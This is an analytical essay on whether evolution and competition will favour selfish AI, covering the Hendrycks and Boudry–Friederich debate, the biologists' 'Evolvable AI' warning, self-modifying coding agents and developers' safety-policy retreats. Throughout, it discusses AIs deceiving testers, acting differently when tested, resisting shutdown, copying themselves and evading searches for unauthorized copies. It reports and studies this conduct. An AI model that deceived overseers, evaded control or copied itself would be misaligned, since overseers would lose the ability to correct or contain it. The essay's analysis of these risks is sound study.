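The strength of this objection depends largely on how long a generation lasts. With a new model every six months, 50 generations would take 25 years, and developers would have many chances to improve their tests. If an agent's instructions changed every day and the most profitable version survived, 50 generations would take less than two months.

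Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. But if users give high ratings to comforting falsehoods, and a developer uses those ratings to train the next model, successful deception does affect which habits survive.

Boudry also replies that breeders selected dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genes. This shows that people can domesticate something whose workings they don't understand, but not that they can do it safely. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention crops such as potatoes that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. An AI might also behave differently when someone is testing it, which a potato can't do.

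### Competition between breeders

Hendrycks worries mainly that competition prevents developers from choosing the AIs they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers prefer safe airlines. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Some early critics of nuclear power expected competition to erode its safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

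These examples show that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that customers will make AI safe. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own passengers, while an AI that deceives a client's competitors may harm only people who never bought it. Boudry attributes much of the progress in nuclear safety to public fear of radiation and the strict rules that followed. Hendrycks also wants strict rules, so the nuclear case supports his remedy as much as their optimism.

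Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than either industry. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can test for them. A general-purpose AI could fail in many ways that nobody has thought of. They reply that such an AI will also face many kinds of tests, none of which would reward selfishness. This is plausible if the tests measure what they should. If most of the tests shared a weakness, such as relying on the AI's own report of what it did, adding more of the same kind would help little.

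Boudry extends the argument to states. Governments may want powerful weapons, but even hostile ones don't want AIs that turn on their makers. This is a good reason to think no government would knowingly select disloyal AIs. But a loyal AI weapon can still harm the people it is used against, and a government that is losing a war might deploy an AI before finding out whether it is loyal.

### Many breeders and bad ones

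Scientists who warn about AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution have objected that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, and users, hobbyists and criminals want different things. Boudry replies that domestication has normally worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and often without meaning to. He adds that breeders with different aims should make it less likely that all AIs evolve towards the same selfish type, just as dogs have evolved in many directions.

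He is right that selection by many breeders differs from blind selection. But variety only protects against all AIs becoming alike, and a few could still be dangerous. If 1,000 breeders each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of producing a dangerous AI, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did. A dangerous AI could also harm more people than a vicious dog, because anyone who obtained it could copy it.

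Variety also depends on breeders wanting different things. Dogs diverged because some people wanted to herd sheep and others wanted company. Dairy farmers in many countries wanted more milk, so they bred cows for higher yields without a common plan. If AI companies all need to cut costs and keep users, they may likewise select for similar traits.

When there are many breeders, each may also take less care than a sole breeder would, because each can rely on the others' testing instead of doing their own. In Lo and Zhao's model, careful selection survives only if enough people already practise it, even if it brings them some private benefit. A group of careful breeders could therefore keep one another careful, but a few among many careless ones would probably give up.

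Boudry treats AIs bred for harmful purposes separately. If a company selects an AI for how well it keeps users hooked, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. He compares this to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. Calling the AI selfish would draw attention away from the people who selected it.

This is right about who is responsible, but it doesn't mean the company chose every trait. Suppose the company keeps whichever version of a chatbot people use for the most hours. That version might subtly discourage users from seeing their friends, though nobody at the company thought of this or wanted it. Darwin called this kind of selection unconscious, because breeders changed a breed without meaning to, and distinguished it from methodical selection, in which they aimed at a particular result. *The concepts of “domestication” and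 “artificial selection”* explains that he thought unconscious selection had played a fundamental part in domestication, since natural selection inevitably continued in environments that people had made. A domesticated population can therefore evolve traits that nobody chose.

### When the breeders are under selection

Competition can also determine which breeders survive. Suppose ten equally large companies sell AI agents, and nine refuse to sell agents that break rules. If the tenth company's sales grew by a fifth every year while the others' stayed level, it would have about half the market after 12 years. Rule-breaking agents would become much more common even though people controlled the copying of every agent and none of the nine companies changed its policy.

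Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a market can produce results that none of its members intended. They could reply that the tenth company grew only because customers preferred its agents, so human wishes still decided the outcome. That is true, and the company would shrink if customers punished rule-breaking. But the customers may not be the people harmed by it, and a company that wants to stay honest can't change what its rivals' customers buy. So to judge whether competition will favour selfish AIs, one has to know what makes a breeder succeed as well as who controls reproduction.

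### What Hendrycks could reply

Hendrycks doesn't appear to have answered Boudry and Friederich in print. But in the appendix to his 2023 paper, he replies to Cowen that competition limits which AIs people can choose without falling behind. That reply is also an argument against Boudry and Friederich, and it describes the problem the nine companies face.

Hendrycks also warns that people may come to depend on an AI too much to replace it. A breeder can quickly remove a vicious dog, but a hospital that ran on one AI might have to keep using it for months after discovering a serious fault. This is probably his best reply to Boudry and Friederich, because their account depends on people being able to discard the AIs they don't want.

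He also writes that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show either that it won't happen or that it will be weak because AIs adapt slowly, differ little or hardly compete. Boudry and Friederich don't need to show any of this, because selection on AIs could be strong and still favour docility, just as breeders put dogs under strong selection and made them gentler.

### Going feral

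Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs began copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, blind selection could take over. The AIs would compete for computing time and money, and after many generations they might seek dominance and resist being switched off. As an extreme example, *The Selfish Machine* cites a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which the military walls off a huge robot factory and lets millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners reproduce, so the robots become steadily smarter and deadlier.

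In 2024, Boudry and Friederich wrote that it was hard to rule out completely that someone would set up such a contest on purpose or release AIs by mistake. Boudry has since written that AIs will plausibly go feral at some point, through accident or malice. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects defenders to use domesticated AIs to contain any that escape, much as security firms contain computer viruses. His optimism now depends on this defence as well as on AIs remaining domesticated.

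AIs might also become feral without escaping. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies hand more and more decisions to AIs, eventually including how to develop new ones. By Boudry and Friederich's test, those AIs would become less domesticated with each decision handed over. Both sides therefore accept that AIs would be dangerous if people lost control of their reproduction. They disagree about whether competition will lead people to give up that control, and whether AIs could become selfish before then.

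### Evolution and responsibility

In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, rejects biological metaphors for engineered systems altogether. She argues that people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for true evolution. She applies this even to human genes. If AI affects which people have children, and people know this, she considers the process more like engineering than evolution.

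Boudry and Friederich's domestication analogy is also biological, though it at least includes a breeder who can be held responsible. Bryson's objection concerns who is answerable for AI, so it could be right even if Hendrycks's predictions were accurate. People can also be responsible for an outcome that natural selection helps explain. A hospital that overuses antibiotics is responsible for doing so, and natural selection explains why resistant bacteria follow.

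Hendrycks criticizes AI scientists who regard the replacement of humans by machines as natural or even desirable, and argues that they confuse evolution with progress. He doesn't use evolution to excuse anyone, but his language can still make choices hard to see. If a company shortens its safety tests to release a product first, people there could have decided otherwise, but saying that natural selection favours selfish AIs leaves them out.

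## The biologists' warning about AI that can evolve

Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to take over only if AIs start reproducing without human supervision. In April 2026, three scientists warned that this could happen soon. Eörs Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist, Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. Their article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *Evolvable AI* (2026), is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution.

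Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying. In the ecosystem scenario, AIs evolve in open environments where nobody sets the criteria, and the AIs that persist and spread become more common. The two scenarios correspond to domesticated and feral AI. Müller and colleagues agree that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they think breeding could weaken human control until it turns into the ecosystem scenario.

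They also think evolving AIs could become dangerous long before they matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. Harm also doesn't require intent. When cyanobacteria evolved photosynthesis, they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. But these changes took a very long time, so they are poor evidence about how soon AI could become dangerous.

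### Parasites in Tierra

The best evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes from programs much simpler than today's AIs. In 1990, the biologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer with about thirty instructions, as adaptivesoftware recounts in *The artificial life lesson*. Ray had the idea in the late 1970s, when a stranger from MIT's AI laboratory mentioned that a program could copy itself, and he immediately thought of adding mutation.

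Tierra's programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Ray gave them no other goal. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, some programs evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and used what they needed from their neighbours. Their hosts evolved resistance, and hyperparasites then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperating programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

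None of these programs could plan or understand anything, so Tierra shows that copying, errors and competition can be enough to produce parasitism. Tierra is weaker evidence about commercial AIs, which spread because people find them useful, since its programs could spread without being useful to anyone.

A later system, Avida, was closer to a breeder scenario. It kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded programs for performing logical tasks. Conflict still evolved, and in experiments with hosts and parasites, that conflict repeatedly led to more complex functions. Choosing what an environment rewards therefore doesn't give its designers full control over what evolves.

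### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Müller and colleagues argue that some AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia developed in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody found a practical way to build one, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

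*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps a growing archive of coding agents. In each round, the system selects parents from the archive, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on programming problems, adds the successful ones to the archive and discards the rest. Later agents can descend from any agent in the archive, so a line that seems unpromising can still lead to a better design.

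Over 80 rounds, the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20 to 50 percent. A leading open-source agent scored 53 percent at the time. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reports that the system's score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Boudry objects that people chose these benchmarks and so determined which agents had offspring. The agents also couldn't change how the system selected parents or maintained the archive. For both reasons, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario.

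Some other systems give people less direct control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, so in the Red Queen Gödel Machine the test evolves too, becoming harder as the agent improves.

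This weakens Boudry's point but doesn't refute it. The researchers still decide how the test can change, and they can stop the experiment. But they no longer fix all the criteria in advance, so they would have to check both what the evolving test rewards and how well the agents perform.

### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

An AI could save what it had learned in an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model, and every later copy could start with that adapter. By contrast, a mouse that learns to open a latch doesn't pass the skill to its offspring through its genes. Biologists call passing on acquired traits Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms did this.

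AIs could also borrow useful traits from unrelated systems, much as bacteria exchange genes. Developers already merge models by combining their parameters. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explains in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that a language model might go further by predicting what it needs to survive and replicate and then finding the code, rather than waiting for a lucky mutation.

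Boudry and Friederich cite similar differences as reasons to think AI evolution is less Darwinian, and so less likely to produce selfishness, while Müller and colleagues cite them as reasons to think it could be faster and harder to control. Both could be right, because directed changes speed up evolution towards the goals of whoever directs them. AIs could become more useful and obedient sooner if developers choose the changes, or better at spreading sooner if AIs that copy themselves choose them.

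### A new major transition

A 1995 book by Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith popularized the idea of major evolutionary transitions. In a major transition, life changes how it stores and passes on information, or separate units combine into a larger one that evolves as a whole. For example, DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Brooks counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

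Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could be the next major evolutionary transition. They point out that AI systems are becoming more complex, that adapters and merges provide new forms of inheritance, and that teams of agents are beginning to act as single units. But they acknowledge that two conditions remain unmet, because people still maintain the machines that AIs run on and deployment policies limit open-ended evolution.

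Brooks replies that the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they don't yet show that a major transition is under way. For instance, a team of agents counts as a new evolutionary unit only if whole teams reproduce and compete. If a company assembles a team for one job and then disbands it, nothing inherits the team's organization.

Paul Rainey, another evolutionary biologist, has proposed that humans and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he imagines parents copying the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices, so that selection would act on each person and their AI as a pair. Rainey and Michael Hochberg later argued that the outcome would depend on governance, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*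 (2025).

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues object to the domestication analogy mainly because farmers could breed sweeter sugar beet or cows that gave more milk without making them harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and each success reduces the cognitive advantage that has allowed people to control other species.

Boudry's counterexample is chess programs. Decades of work by programmers have made them far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control, which shows that greater cognitive ability doesn't always weaken control. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that is good at writing software and finding security flaws has skills that could also help it escape from a test environment, so it matters which abilities developers are selecting for.

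Suppose half of 100 AIs are highly capable and half are less so. People can reliably control 45 of the 50 less capable AIs and 35 of the 50 highly capable ones, which is 80 percent of the total. Developers then make one copy of each less capable AI and two of each highly capable one, and retire the originals. The table shows how the result depends on whether they test the copies for controllability and discard those that fail.

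| Share of uncontrollable copies that tests detect | Share of remaining copies that people can control |
|---|---|
| **None** | 77% |
| **Half** | 87% |
| **Half of the less capable, a tenth of the highly capable** | 80% |

Without testing, control declines even though nobody wanted uncontrollable AIs. With good testing, the AIs become both more capable and easier to control, as Boudry would expect. In the last row, the highly capable AIs usually pass the tests, which cancels most of the benefit. Müller and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest if capable AIs are also harder to test.

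### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter to PNAS, arguing that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They write that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour and could therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If an AI fails once in 10,000 tasks on average, 1,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. Developers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But if a million users each gave the AI one task, they would encounter about 100 failures. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use.

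Müller and colleagues also worry that AIs could gain influence over people through deception and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. The April article said that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, whereas the reply says that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. The reply argues that this copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though it doesn't attribute the copying itself to evolution.

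The biologists think regulators should act without waiting for agreement about how likely this is. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they argue that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

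Boudry thinks this ignores the harm that caution can do. When Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, for instance, they withheld protection against COVID-19, which caused far more clots. He accepts that a principle limited to irreversible catastrophes might be reasonable. The declaration also requires measures to be cost-effective, so it doesn't support planning for the worst case regardless of the drawbacks. But banning the release of self-replicating agents, which Boudry also supports, would sacrifice far fewer benefits than halting AI research.

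Müller and colleagues also find it alarming that their intuitions agree with Hendrycks's. This agreement is weak evidence, because they had read his 2023 paper and rely on it for their argument about breeding. Appealing to intuition is also odd in a reply whose full title describes the threat as "too grave to be left to intuition".

The last dispute was over the April article's question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a new disease before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists had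 expected influenza to cause the next pandemic.

### Controlling replication

*Evolvable AI* proposes three main kinds of control. Developers would need human approval before an AI could deploy itself or run on new computers. They would treat adapters, merges and other model variants as genetic material, recording where each came from and reviewing it before use. They would also test routinely for deception, to make deceptive variants less likely to spread. Müller and colleagues want these controls alongside licensing, staged releases and audits.

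Above all, the biologists want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete, because imperfect control favours the AIs that can evade it. Suppose a million copies of an AI are running without permission, and 100 of them are good at hiding. Each search removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and no new copies appear between searches. After three searches, about one ordinary copy and about a dozen evasive ones remain.

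| | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| **After one search** | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| **After two searches** | about 100 | 25 | 20% |
| **After three searches** | about 1 | 12 or 13 | 93% |

Only about 14 of the million copies remain, and almost all of them are evasive. If the evasive copies tripled between searches, their number would still grow by half each round. If they couldn't copy themselves, they would soon disappear. Control over reproduction therefore matters as much as Müller and colleagues say, but imperfect control can still shrink a population if each copy, including any new variant that is even better at hiding, leaves fewer than one surviving successor on average.

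A regulator would also need to know which systems require such controls. Rana and Singh (2026) propose an "evolvability risk assessment" in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS on 10 July. The assessment would examine whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code carry over to later versions, how those versions come to differ, what determines which ones last, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud computers.

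Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry and test that it can be shut down before release. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of their proposals are yes-or-no rules, and their letter doesn't give a level of evolvability at which controls should begin. A customer service agent might already keep its memories, change its prompts and stay in use because of good user ratings. The average number of unauthorized successors per copy would be a more useful threshold, since a population that averages fewer than one would die out.

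Centralized control would be hardest to apply to openly released models, because a licence could restrict future releases but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Countries would also have to agree on the rules. As with a flash war, one careless participant could be enough to cause the disaster, because an agent that escaped from a country with weak controls could spread to computers in a country with strict ones.

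## Whether AI developers behave as the race models predict

The biologists' controls and most of the remedies in Hendrycks's textbook would bind developers who compete with one another. How willing developers would be to accept these measures depends on whether they already sacrifice safety for competitive position because their rivals do, and whether they could stop if their rivals stopped. The models make different predictions about how developers would react.

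| If the race is | When rivals drop precautions, a developer | When rivals adopt precautions, a developer | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A prisoner's dilemma** | drops its own | still drops its own | Penalties |
| **A stag hunt** | drops its own | adopts them too | Assurance about rivals |
| **A market that rewards safety** | keeps its own and gains customers | tries to do better still | Well-informed customers |

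Examples of companies loosening their rules together fit both of the first two models, which differ only in what a developer does when its rivals are careful. Repeated play makes even that difference less clear, because a company in a long-running prisoner's dilemma may also match what its rivals do, as in the tit-for-tat strategy.

### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattack or biological weapons needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

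As an exception, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this exception when the framework appeared.

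The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a downward spiral. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50 percent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop just over 50 percent, but a rival with the same rule could not weaken its own, because OpenAI's would still be more protective. No developer that follows the rule can therefore lower its safeguards below those of the least careful developer.

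The condition about overall risk is weaker, because each company applies it to itself. If a careless release creates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and five other companies each add two percentage points by relaxing their safeguards, each of the five may consider its own contribution small, even though together they double the risk.

OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The conditions on the exception don't apply to these ordinary judgements. The group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision, and the board can reverse it. All this is evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from careless rivals and wanted room to respond, but not that it has relaxed a safeguard for that reason.

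### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It withdrew that unconditional promise in the policy's third version (February 2026), attributing the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

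The developer's own words are close to the textbook's account of a race. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. A stag hunt can fail this way too, when one hunter leaves first because he expects the others to leave.

Anthropic kept three promises that depend on its competitors. These promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

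| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| **All competitors with such models have strong safeguards** | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

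The first promise fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a strong team with a comfortable lead can be careful and still win. The second is what a player in a stag hunt would promise. None of the three promises requires a delay when close rivals have weak safeguards, the situation that worries Hendrycks most.

The second promise would also be hard to trigger, because Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing such evidence, the chance of all four providing it would be 41 percent.

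Competition may not be the whole explanation. A pause could have become too expensive for Anthropic whatever its rivals did, and a collective action problem is a more flattering reason to give than lost revenue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the explanation from competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong, and reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised in the new version to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, so the policy did not become looser in every respect. But the company can rewrite such a policy whenever it likes, and it had listed three more versions by the end of May 2026.

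The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic's decision fits the first half of that cycle. Confirming the second half would require evidence that a rival loosened its own rules in response.

### The statement against Anthropic

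On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They write that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support. Hendrycks signed it, as did Steven Pinker, whose Leviathan game appears in the textbook. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

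According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's own policy confirms that it dropped the commitments. The number of signatures shows how widely people share the criticism, but it is little evidence of Anthropic's motives, and some signatories run AI companies themselves.

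It is a little odd for Hendrycks to single out one company, since he teaches that competition can force even well-meaning developers to cut corners. The organizers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and explain that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The statement could also work as the mutual coercion the textbook describes, with disapproval as the penalty, but penalizing one competitor doesn't change the others' incentives. If Anthropic lost customers to a less careful company as a result, the race could become more dangerous.

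In Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, an Anthropic spokesperson answered the company's critics in general terms. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety as well.

Whether that defence works depends on how rivals respond to Anthropic. Suppose a careless developer working alone would run a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careful competitor would add a separate 1 percent risk. If the careless developer copied the careful one's safeguards, its risk might fall to 3 percent, and the total would be about 4 percent, lower than if the careful company didn't exist. If the careless developer hurried because it had a competitor, its risk might rise to 6 percent, and the total would be about 7 percent, higher than if the careful company didn't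 exist, even though that company behaved the same way as in the first case.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, raises a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether people can justify building a technology that threatens everyone by saying that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who builds it for this reason must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary. By this standard, a company that blames a collective action problem must be working to end it.

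### Companies that slowed down

In June 2026, Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In September, the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*. These calls are consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in both games every player prefers joint restraint to joint racing. A company can also call for a slowdown without slowing down. Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in the same month as its proposal.

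OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is better evidence because it involved a sacrifice. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work and slowing the model's development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited this finding and its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. Its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

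So a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI's slowdown was short. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described the stronger safeguards the model would need. The company had released Astra by 15 September, less than six weeks after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

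OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework during those weeks. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so doing so isn't a sign of bad faith. Still, a company that revises its rules just as they begin to constrain it can decide for itself how long to hold back. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution, since a company whose agents break into other companies' systems risks lawsuits and lost customers. A developer may take precautions against that kind of harm in any of the three models.

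Other changes point towards racing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were now pursuing military work they had once broadly prohibited. Each may have feared falling behind the others, but governments had also become important customers, and that alone could explain the change.

### Cooperation between rivals

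Companies that compete for customers have also tested each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI evaluated two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic evaluated four of OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse. Advertising alone does not explain why a company would publish a result favourable to its competitor. The tests gave each company some of the assurance that a stag hunt requires, though neither had to delay a product to take part.

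The two companies cooperated again on the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They then restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

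Each company gave up scientific prestige and, by withholding the dates, the chance to show who was first. Companies competing purely for position would not be expected to do that. But both were hurrying to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and publishing the methods could have helped attackers against them, so staying silent may have been best for each company whatever the other did. The government's involvement makes it even harder to tell what the companies would have done alone.

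The restraint also covered only publication and use, not research. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their continued testing by arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic had made the same argument about competition when it ended its promise to pause, but this time the argument concerned rivals outside the United States.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter on cyber defence in August. The signatories urged defenders to fix old weaknesses quickly, and predicted more complicated attacks as companies kept building models able to carry them out. They were cooperating on the effects of the race without addressing its speed.

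OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival finish first, which Hendrycks cites in the textbook, would go much further. OpenAI made the promise in its 2018 charter, which left the details to case-by-case agreements and suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise has not ended OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios reported.

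OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a rival that is safe enough and close enough to success, but it decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, so it can keep competing without openly breaking the promise. The promise would also take effect when stopping was hardest, with success near and investors expecting a share of the profits. It is therefore weak evidence of cooperation until OpenAI acts on it.

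### Whether safety sells

The policy analyst Will Rinehart rejects the premise that competition and safety conflict, arguing that competition rewards better alignment. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. A business has little reason to keep paying for an agent that ignores its instructions, so a developer that fixes the problem should gain customers from one that doesn't.

The signatories of the November statement implicitly accept part of this argument. If Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, that reputation must be worth something. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, though investors may have cared more about what its models can do. The dispute is over whether companies are rewarded for being safe or for seeming safe. Outsiders can't easily inspect a developer's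 precautions against rare disasters, so a company could cut them for years without losing customers.

The market also does little to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which didn't choose the agents that broke into its systems. So Rinehart's argument could be right about everyday reliability while the race models are right about precautions against catastrophe.

### Evidence that could decide between the models

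Researchers would need to know what developers do, such as how many weeks they test each model before release and what share of their computing power and staff they devote to safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts assesses companies' safety practices. The index can show that one company is more careful than another, but not whether competition caused the difference. One of the reviewers, David Krueger, and the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, also signed the November statement, so the two are not wholly independent.

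Researchers can't assign real companies to be ahead or behind, as they can with volunteers in an experiment, but events outside the rivals' control sometimes change the competition. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 days after its release in June 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported on 6 July that the restrictions were over. If competition makes developers less careful, Anthropic's rivals should have tested their models for longer during those weeks. Even if they did, the cause would be uncertain, because the restrictions also gave them reason to think the government might restrict their models next.

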